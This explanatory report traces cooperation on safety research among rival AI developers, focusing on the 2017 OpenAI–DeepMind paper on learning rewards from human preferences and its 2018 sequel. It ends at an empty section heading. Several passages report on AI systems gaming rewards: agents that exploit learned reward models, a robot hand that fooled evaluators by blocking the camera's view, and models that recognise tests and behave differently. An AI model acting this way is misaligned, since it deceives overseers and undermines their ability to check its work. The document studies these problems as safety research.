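# Joint safety research by rival AI developers, from the 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind work to 2026

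## What counts as joint safety research, and who takes part?

Joint safety research is work that two or more competing AI developers contribute to, aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm may come from misuse, error, or a system's pursuit of goals that nobody intended. A developer can contribute researchers' time, access to a model, confidential information, money, computing power or a promise about its future conduct. Most participants are frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. An early example is a 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind on training software from human preferences. By late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a common standards body.

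### The frontier developers

A coalition of nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI division of SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The defendants make a reasonable list of the American frontier developers. Google's models come from its subsidiary Google DeepMind. SpaceX acquired its AI business by merging with Elon Musk's xAI, as TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* reported in August. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu also release large models, but they play little part in the cooperation described here, which is largely American.

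Several of the rivals were founded by people who had left OpenAI. Dario Amodei and other former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started a smaller competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, in 2025. DeepMind was founded separately in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014.

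The companies compete first on the models themselves, and the leaders are close. In late November 2026 the technology writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the best public models of both Anthropic and OpenAI at about 174 points on an index by the research organisation Epoch AI. On a second index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The companies also release new models often. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists seven from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November, and Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from those three and Meta in the year to that point.

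Customers can switch easily between such similar products, and prices reflect this. TecAdmin lists the same price for Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models, at 8 dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends and 40 dollars per million that the model returns. Parekh estimates annualised revenue at 81 billion dollars for Anthropic and about 70 billion for OpenAI, and commitments to buy computing power at about 895 billion for Anthropic and 750 billion for OpenAI. By these figures, which a blogger compiled and which deserve some caution, both companies have promised to spend roughly ten times their annualised revenue.

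Developers also compete for staff. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired one researcher away from Apple with a pay package worth more than 200 million dollars. Computing power has begun to replace some of this labour. AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now do much of the developers' own research work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that agents in OpenAI's research organisation supplied 5.7 workdays for every human workday as of November 2026. The same report, from the evaluation group Apollo Research, notes an expectation among the companies that an early advantage could compound into a lasting one once models help to build their successors. A company that believes this has reason to guard even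 small advantages, which affects every decision about what to share.

### Safety research and capability research

Interpretability is a clear example of safety research. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings to explain why it produced a particular output, which could help a developer catch a fault that the output alone does not show. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, whatever the effect on safety. In inference-time scaling, for example, a model uses extra computing power to generate intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, credits this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. The written steps, called the model's chain of thought, also give safety researchers some indication of how the model reached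 its answer, so a technique that improves performance can also be useful for safety research.

Other work belongs to both kinds from the start. The most important case is based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system tries an action and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes actions with high rewards more frequent. The reward for chess is easy to write down, with one point for a win and none for a loss, but no such formula exists for a helpful or tactful answer. A formula that only approximates what the developer wants can also do damage, because the system may learn to collect the reward without doing the intended task.

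One remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), bases the reward on human judgements. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, and developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would approve of a given behaviour and supplies the rewards in training. RLHF improves alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. It also makes for a better product, because people will pay for a model that does what they ask. Two rivals that develop such a method together therefore make each other's systems both safer and more appealing to customers, and no contract can neatly separate the two effects.

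Much cooperation concerns evaluation, the systematic assessment of what a model can do, where it is vulnerable and what effects it may have. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, which allows comparison between models. Red teaming is more open-ended. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines it as an active search by dedicated people for "vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse". Neither method is fully reliable. Pistillo and colleagues point out that models are increasingly able to recognise a test and behave differently, and that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. This is a reason to let a second developer examine the same model with different tests, although a model that recognises one company's tests may also recognise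 another's.

### Forms of cooperation

The loosest form is open publication. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each company decided what to disclose and had no further obligation to its rivals. Such one-sided disclosures are often hard to compare. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measure of progress in its base models, which developers rarely release. But as Parekh explains, each company computes such a measure on its own data, so outsiders cannot compare the results cleanly.

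Co-authored papers require somewhat more. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, has 59 authors from 30 institutions, including OpenAI, Google Brain and Google Research. The companies gave staff time and let their researchers exchange ideas before publication, but did not commit to following the recommendations. According to a note on the first page, most authors do not necessarily endorse the whole report.

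Felstead, a lawyer who studies how competition law treats this kind of cooperation, has a table of seven forms that starts at the next level of contact. He describes each form and gives a rationale for it. The table below follows his descriptions, but the order, from loosest to most binding, and the last column are inferences from them.

| Form | What the developers do | Expected benefit | What a company reveals or gives up |
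|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing and cross-red teaming | Develop and run standardised evaluations together | Better detection of dangerous behaviour, including in one company's blind spots | Access to its models, and control over who finds their faults |
| Incident sharing | Tell each other about safety incidents and near-misses | Faster learning from failures, fewer repeated mistakes | Embarrassing facts that could reach customers or courts |
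| Information sharing | Exchange alignment methods, evaluation metrics and best practices | Rapid adoption of effective techniques, less duplicated work | Research results that a rival can use without paying |
| Pooling of computing power and other resources | Share infrastructure for safety work | Faster and more intensive testing, support for smaller developers | Capacity that could have trained or run its own products |
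| Joint model development | Build models together for safety evaluation and benchmarking | Common evaluation tools, easier comparison | Staff time and some knowledge of its training methods |
| Standard-setting | Develop and adopt open technical standards for evaluations and model governance | A higher safety baseline, results that outsiders can audit | Freedom to choose its own tests and thresholds |
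| Developmental pause | Stop development when a model breaches a safety threshold | Time to investigate and reduce the danger | Time, revenue and perhaps its lead |

Practice has so far been looser than some of these descriptions. The best-known example of the first row is a 2025 cross-evaluation, in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models. They did not build a standard set of tests together, and they tested only models that had already been released to the public. Felstead counts this restriction as a shortfall, because testing before release would leave more time to act on the findings.

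Proposals for incident sharing date back to at least 2020, when Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers disclose more about AI incidents, including through collaborative channels. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an information-sharing agreement, a contract under which developers tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats or dangerous capabilities. Felstead found very few public details of how it works.

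Pooling money is similar to pooling computing power, but money is easier to give. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a 2 million dollar Societal Resilience Fund, which pays for research on topics such as watermarks for AI-generated media. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares known spending of this kind with the 33.9 billion dollars of private investment in generative AI in 2024. A company can contribute to a fund for outside researchers without showing its partner anything, so formal cooperation can involve less disclosure than an informal exchange of methods between two research teams.

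Common standards were still a plan in the autumn of 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination and said each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

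For agreed limits on development, the most detailed design in Felstead's account is a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for "coordinated pausing". It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research from publication.
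3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause their own work on similar models, again without publishing related research.
4. Investigators analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only if it meets certain safety thresholds.

Because of the ban on publication, cooperation at this end of the scale can mean telling the public less. The scheme's legal form determines how binding it is. In a voluntary version, developers make no commitment and face only public pressure to pause. In a contractual version, they promise each other to commission the tests, report failures and stop work.

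Outsiders cannot always tell the two apart. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that paying subscribers sued the four companies six days later over what they called an illegal deal. The plaintiffs did not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

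### Direct work, intermediaries and outside testers

Developers can work together directly or through an intermediary. Felstead prefers direct work for the more demanding forms of collaboration, because it allows binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise and resources. An intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum suits high-level principles, joint policy statements and some sharing of information. It can also raise money, as the Forum does for its AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research. In principle the two channels complement each other, though an intermediary with many members tends to move only as fast as its most reluctant member.

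Testing by governments and independent evaluators is a separate activity that this report does not cover. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models for the federal government, although ETV Bharat reports complaints from within the industry that it lacks the expertise and funding to evaluate the most complex systems. METR, a nonprofit, measures the capabilities of AI models from outside the companies. Brundage and colleagues likewise treat third-party auditing as a separate mechanism, an alternative to a developer's assessment of itself. A developer that gives an outside evaluator access does not reveal its secrets to a competitor, which largely removes the central difficulty of joint research. For example, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, which no other developer needs to take part in.

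Some arrangements combine independent testing with an agreement between rivals. Under the contractual version of coordinated pausing, developers would hire a third party to run the evaluations, and their agreement would require them to warn each other of a failure and to stop work.

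## What did OpenAI and DeepMind do together in 2017?

In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on how to train software using people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written reward. The method is an early form of RLHF, which developers later applied to language models. The two organisations were already competing for researchers. OpenAI's founders had started it less than two years earlier, partly to keep Google and DeepMind from being the first to build the most powerful forms of AI.

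### The rivalry from 2015 to 2017

The best evidence of the founders' motives is a set of emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others later that year, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, a summary of the emails by the newsletter Transformer.

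Musk worried more about DeepMind itself. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email that month, which OpenAI later published, he told colleagues that DeepMind's chance of building a true artificial mind was growing every year.

Fortune (2026) reports that at the trial in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist". Musk was the plaintiff and was describing events from more than ten years earlier, so the emails are better evidence. According to Fortune (2024), his phrase "counterweight to Google" dates from 2018, after the joint paper, when he wanted to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla.

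The rivalry affected hiring from the start. The day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make very large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, according to PC Gamer, Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". These accounts all come from OpenAI's side, and DeepMind's managers may have seen things differently.

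In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely. OpenAI was then a nonprofit without a commercial product. Dario Amodei, who worked on safety there, said in an interview that it had about 55 staff (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). The safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to start. Amodei said OpenAI and DeepMind had quite similar outlooks. Both concentrated on reinforcement learning across many environments, and both had safety teams.

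They also used each other's published work. In July 2017 OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever reported to Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. That month he also urged Musk to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage" for OpenAI. He wanted to increase its graphics processors from 600 to 5,000, and estimated that Google Brain, a Google research group separate from DeepMind, had about 100,000. The joint paper had appeared a month earlier, so the two labs were evidently able to cooperate on safety while competing in other areas.

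### Cooperation before the joint paper

Researchers from Google and OpenAI had already written about safety together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors: Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI, Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford University. Amodei moved to OpenAI within weeks of its publication, and an OpenAI staff announcement in August 2016 introduced him as a main co-author. Christiano later joined him there.

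The six authors wrote about accidents. As *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) recounts, they used the word for cases in which a designer had a certain objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the finished system produced harmful and unexpected results. They drew on about 170 earlier papers and described five problems, which a cleaning robot can illustrate:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster.
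- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward for a clean room by switching off its camera, so that it sees no dirt.
- **Scalable oversight:** the owner has time to check only a small part of the robot's work, and the robot must learn from that.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out new ways to mop but must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** a robot that learned its job in an office must also behave well on a factory floor.

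Such problems suited cooperation because researchers could study them in simple systems, without access to anyone's secrets. Amodei preferred this kind of work. He told Wired that researchers should "study the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today" (quoted in Axios, 2017). He thought the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems, according to a blogger's notes of a discussion that July (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017). The 2017 paper applied this approach to scalable oversight, and its experiments also produced a case of reward hacking.

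Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, on 28 September 2016 (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). It aimed to improve public understanding of AI and develop best practices for the field. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was one of its chairs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why tech giants are forming an AI coalition*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reported at the time that the founders also planned to invite academics, nonprofits and specialists in policy and ethics onto the board. OpenAI was not a founding member. The Partnership was a place for discussion and recommendations, and its aims did not require competitors to run experiments together.

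### Authors, announcements and terms

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) together. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked on it at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, worked on it at DeepMind. In the conference version that December, Christiano and colleagues listed Brown at Google Brain and explained in a footnote that he had done the work at OpenAI. Amodei had earlier moved the other way, from Google Brain to OpenAI, and the two organisations were competing for staff.

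DeepMind announced the results on 12 June 2017 and OpenAI on 13 June. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) of DeepMind argued in *Learning through human feedback* that safety research needs to be "open and collaborative" so that as many developers as possible adopt the best practices. They mentioned the Partnership on AI as another sign of this commitment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gave a more technical reason, that AI systems become safer if people no longer have to write the systems' goals by hand. Neither side discussed the competition between them.

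No formal agreement has come to light. Both announcements describe a continuing collaboration, and OpenAI wrote that the two organisations planned to keep working on long-term safety, but neither mentions a contract, a budget or a division of rights. In the paper, the authors thank OpenAI and DeepMind for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration". In his introduction to the Amodei interview, Wiblin wrote that OpenAI was cooperating closely with DeepMind to share safety research and to prevent a race to deploy technologies before anyone had shown them to be safe. This was an interviewer's summary, and neither company made such a promise in its announcement.

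OpenAI negotiated written terms when money was at stake. In 2016 it signed a non-disclosure agreement with Microsoft and discussed a three-year term sheet for cheap computing power. The work with DeepMind apparently needed nothing similar. The two labs published the method, the settings and the instructions to the people who judged the clips, so neither had a secret to protect once the paper was out.

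The project also seems to have been a small part of OpenAI's plans. On 12 June, the day of DeepMind's announcement, Sutskever sent Musk a progress report with sections on computing power, the video game Dota 2, robotics and training by self-play. The released text does not mention the joint paper.

### Why a hand-written reward can fail

Christiano and colleagues explain why a reward can be hard to write, using the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer would have to express "clean" or "scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

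In its announcement, OpenAI reported that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The function multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, the work of its motors and its backward movement. The robot learned to flip, but the researchers found the result much less elegant than a flip trained with human feedback.

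Alternatively, a person can demonstrate the task, and the system either copies the behaviour or works out which reward would explain it. This fails when nobody can perform the task, for instance because the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Judging the result is often much easier, since most people can recognise a backflip even if they can't perform or program one.

The most direct way to use such judgements would be for a person to reward every action. But deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks, may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for anyone to watch. The researchers therefore used a reward model, which can score every moment of training while the person sees only a small sample.

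Riad Akrour and colleagues had already trained systems from human preferences in 2012 and 2014, but they asked people to compare whole attempts at a task, which takes about ten times as much human time per comparison as short clips. TAMER, another earlier method, used ratings instead of comparisons and worked on problems that a system could learn far more quickly. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the 2017 paper, presented scale as its main contribution. It combined human feedback with deep reinforcement learning and obtained much more complex behaviour.

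### How the method works

The method trains two neural networks. One is the policy, which chooses the actions of the agent (the simulated robot or game player). The other is the reward model. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent earns more reward, according to the current reward model.
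2. The program selects pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers that the two are impossible to compare.
3. The program refits the reward model to the answers it has collected so far.

A better reward model improves the agent, and a better agent produces new behaviour for the person to judge. Those judgments then improve the reward model. The agent never receives the game's real score or the robotics task's official reward.

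People never give a number in this scheme. The authors found that people could compare two clips much more consistently than they could assign absolute scores. The reward model must produce numbers nonetheless, so the authors needed a formula that connects predicted rewards with choices. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the corresponding sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then:

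P₁ = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the sums are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as R₁ increases relative to the other sum. Only the difference between the sums matters, much as the expected result of a chess game depends on the difference between the players' ratings. Adding the same amount to the reward of every step would not change how clips of equal length compare. The researchers therefore rescale the rewards to a fixed average and spread before they train the agent on them.

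To fit the model, the program needs a measure of how badly it predicted each answer. The authors use the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[μ₁ × ln(P₁) + μ₂ × ln(P₂)]

P₂ is the probability that the person prefers clip 2, which is 1 − P₁, and ln is the natural logarithm. μ₁ and μ₂ represent the person's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if the person chose clip 2, and one half each for a tie. The program leaves out pairs the person could not compare. It adds up the loss over the stored comparisons and adjusts the reward model to reduce the total.

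The authors adjusted the formula for P₁ because people sometimes press the wrong key or misread a clip, even when the difference is obvious. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, with each clip equally likely to be chosen. The adjusted probability is 0.9 × P₁ + 0.1 × 0.5, and the same adjustment applies to P₂.

Suppose the reward model predicts a total reward of 2.0 for clip 1 and 1.0 for clip 2. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the formula gives a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.731, that the person prefers clip 1. The allowance for random answers lowers this to 0.708. If the person prefers clip 1, the loss is −ln(0.708), or 0.345. If the person prefers clip 2, the loss is −ln(0.292), or 1.231, and the program makes a larger change to the model, raising the predicted rewards for the behaviour in clip 2 and lowering those for the behaviour in clip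 1.

The allowance matters most when the model is confident. With totals of 10 and 0, the unadjusted formula gives clip 2 a probability of less than 1 in 20,000, and a single mistaken click on it would produce a loss of 10. The allowance keeps the probability at 5 per cent or more, which limits the loss to about 3, so one mistake distorts the reward model less.

The person compares whole clips and does not have to explain which moments were good. From hundreds of these comparisons, the model learns a reward for each step. For example, if the person tends to prefer clips in which a robot stays upright over clips in which it leans forward, the model can fit these answers only by giving lower rewards to steps in which the robot leans.

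### Which clips the person sees

Human time is scarce, so the program tries to ask useful questions. It trains an ensemble of several reward models with the same design, usually three. Each model learns from a slightly different random sample of the comparisons, and the average of their outputs serves as the reward. To choose new questions, the program draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, has each model predict the person's answer for each pair, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions differ most.

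For example, three models might put the probability that clip 1 wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and at 0.72, 0.70 and 0.69 for another. The program would show the person the first pair, because any answer will prove at least one model badly wrong. The researchers call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing clips at random. They would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the reward model, but left this to future work.

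The program requests many human comparisons at the beginning, when the agent still moves at random and the reward model is untrained. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. The rate of requests then falls gradually but never reaches zero, because a more skilful agent gets into situations that the reward model has not been trained on.

### Experiments on robots and games

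The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, using OpenAI Gym, OpenAI's collection of test environments. The games were the same seven that DeepMind had used in its well-known 2013 work. The researchers hid the tasks' official rewards from the agent and used them only to measure its performance. They also removed indirect hints by blacking out the score on the game screens and by keeping the robotics simulations running when a robot fell over, because the agent could have learned from an early ending that falling was bad.

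Contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm gave most of the feedback. They averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so a full experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. They were instructed to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and given a short guide to each task. For the one-legged robot, they were to prioritize movement to the right and use height to choose between clips that were otherwise about equal. Somebody still had to specify the goal, but in plain English instead of code.

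For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on the official reward itself and on simulated answers, which a program derived from that reward. In the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the official reward, although learning was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, the method did slightly better than training on the official reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model assigns reward to behaviour that usually leads to a high reward later, which gives the agent more guidance along the way.

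Real human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was more useful for teaching it to walk than the official reward's hand-written bonus for staying upright.

The Atari games were harder. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each game, and the results varied widely:

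| Game | Goal in the raters' instructions | Result compared with training on the real score |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shoot enemy ships, avoid being shot | Simulated answers matched it or came close with 3,300 comparisons |
| Pong | Hit the ball past the opponent | Simulated answers matched it or came close with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest | Shoot fish and submarines, collect divers, keep enough air | Simulated answers came near it, but more slowly |
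| Qbert | Change the colour of blocks, avoid enemies and falls | Simulated answers came near it slowly; with human answers the agent never completed the first level |
| Space Invaders | Shoot enemy ships, avoid being shot | Simulated answers never matched it, though the agent often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Break blocks, keep the ball in play | Simulated answers never matched it; the agent scored 20, or 50 with enough comparisons |
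| Enduro | Pass other cars, avoid being passed | Human answers beat it |

On most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of simulated answers 40 per cent smaller. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" offers several possible explanations. Contractors may have made mistakes, different contractors may have judged the same run inconsistently, and their irregular hours may have led to too many answers about the same stage of training. In Qbert, short clips may be confusing.

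In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it almost never discovers what earns points. Human raters rewarded any progress towards another car, which gave the agent something to learn from long before it first passed one. The agent trained on this feedback did better than the standard algorithm trained on the real score, but only about as well as DQN, an older DeepMind algorithm. Human feedback therefore beat the true reward in this game when compared with one algorithm, but this result does not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

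The two announcements describe the same results somewhat differently. Leike and colleagues wrote that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout, although the paper reports substantial improvement on Breakout. OpenAI emphasised strong and sometimes superhuman performance and did not name the games that went badly. Both accounts also call for caution because each result with real human feedback comes from a single training run, whereas the other curves are averages of three or five runs. Such training varies a good deal from run to run, so small differences between the results from human and simulated answers mean little.

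### New behaviours and the cost of feedback

The method is most useful for tasks that have no official reward. The researchers chose three such behaviours and judged the clips themselves. They taught the one-legged robot to do a series of backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, after about 1,300 comparisons, an agent learned to drive level with other cars for much of the game instead of passing them, although changes in the background scenery confused it. These behaviours had no score, so the evidence consists of videos and the researchers' descriptions.

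Sources differ on how much of an agent's behaviour a person had to watch. The abstract in the preprint and the conference paper gives less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, while the abstract on the conference's web page and DeepMind's announcement give about 0.1 per cent. Details in the appendix allow a rough check. In the Atari experiments, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, about 0.55 per cent of the 50 million steps of training. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of video, about 1.1 per cent of the roughly 70 hours of simulated time that OpenAI gave as the robot's total experience. "Less than 1 per cent" is therefore the safer figure, though it is slightly too low for the backflip, the best-known example.

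"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" put the computing cost of one Atari experiment at about $25. It estimated that 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours of work, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, the researchers saw limited value in reducing the number of comparisons much further for tasks like these. DeepMind was more reserved in its announcement, saying that the number would have to fall before the method could work on real-world problems.

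### Failures of the reward model and of human judgement

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. The most important result came when they collected simulated answers only at the beginning of training and never updated the reward model with later ones. On Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they repeated the same rally endlessly.

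This was reward hacking. As the agent improved, it reached situations that did not appear in the early clips, and the reward model rated some of them too highly. The agent could not tell a mistaken reward from a correct one, so it settled into whatever behaviour scored well. When people continue to judge new clips, they can mark such behaviour down, and the next version of the reward model gives it less reward. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue throughout training.

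Other tests supported using short clips and comparisons. In the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on single moments did much worse than one trained on the same number of comparisons between clips. A model trained to predict comparisons also did much better there than one trained to predict scores. In the Atari games, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

Continued feedback does not help if the person misjudges what is on the screen. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators approved. Once the researchers noticed this, they fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. In a task that the evaluators did not understand well, the same kind of deception could have kept earning approval,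 and more comparisons would have reinforced it.

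## What became of the 2017 partnership and its method?

OpenAI and DeepMind announced in 2017 that they would keep working together, and in November 2018 their researchers published a second joint paper, again on Atari games. Researchers, mostly at OpenAI, then applied the method to language models, and OpenAI used it in training its commercial products. By then, several researchers from the first paper had changed employers.

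### The second joint paper

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to fix two weaknesses of the earlier method. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, which leaves the person with nothing useful to judge. Comparisons also provide little information, only a few hundred yes-or-no answers per hour. Recordings of a skilled player help with both problems because they show the agent where to go and what to do there.

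Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Shane Legg worked on the paper at DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei worked on it at OpenAI. Leike, Legg and Amodei had also co-written the 2017 paper.

The agent first learned to imitate the recordings of an expert game tester. It then trained on a reward model that was repeatedly refitted as new comparisons came in. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of human work at the paper's rate of 750 per hour. Contractors made the comparisons in some runs, but in most a program made them using the game score, which was hidden from the agent. The researchers used six of the seven games from 2017 and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which rewards are hard to find by exploring.

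The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games according to the abstract, but in every game except Private Eye according to the results section. The amount of feedback may explain the difference, since the paper also gives seven as the number of games won with only about 1,000 comparisons. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance, and without them the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Enduro, where the tester played rather badly, the demonstrations did harm.

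The table shows average scores for the tester, for agents trained on demonstrations and simulated comparisons, and for agents trained on the same demonstrations and the real game score.

| Game | Expert tester | Learned reward | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
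| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro, measured against a tester who lost at Pong by an average of eight points. They do not claim this for Breakout, where scores varied widely between runs. Agents trained on the real score were usually better, but Ibarz and colleagues consider the comparison unequal because their own agents received feedback on less than 1 per cent of their experience.

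The most important experiment for safety tested for reward hacking. The researchers took a reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although this should have made learning easier, the new agent found loopholes in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed. In the similar 2017 experiment, the reward model had learned only from clips collected early in training, so a lack of data could explain the failure. This time the model had already worked well for one agent, but it failed with another that behaved differently. When feedback continued throughout training, the researchers saw only temporary drops in the real score. They concluded that keeping a person involved prevents reward hacking in Atari games, and did not extend the claim to harder tasks.

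Human judgement also caused problems. In Montezuma's Revenge the annotator marked down deaths, which the game does not punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In 2017 human feedback had trained a four-legged robot to walk better than the official reward had, but here human guidance often backfired. The researchers had only one run with human answers in each game, so these cases are better read as examples than as measurements.

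### Where the authors went

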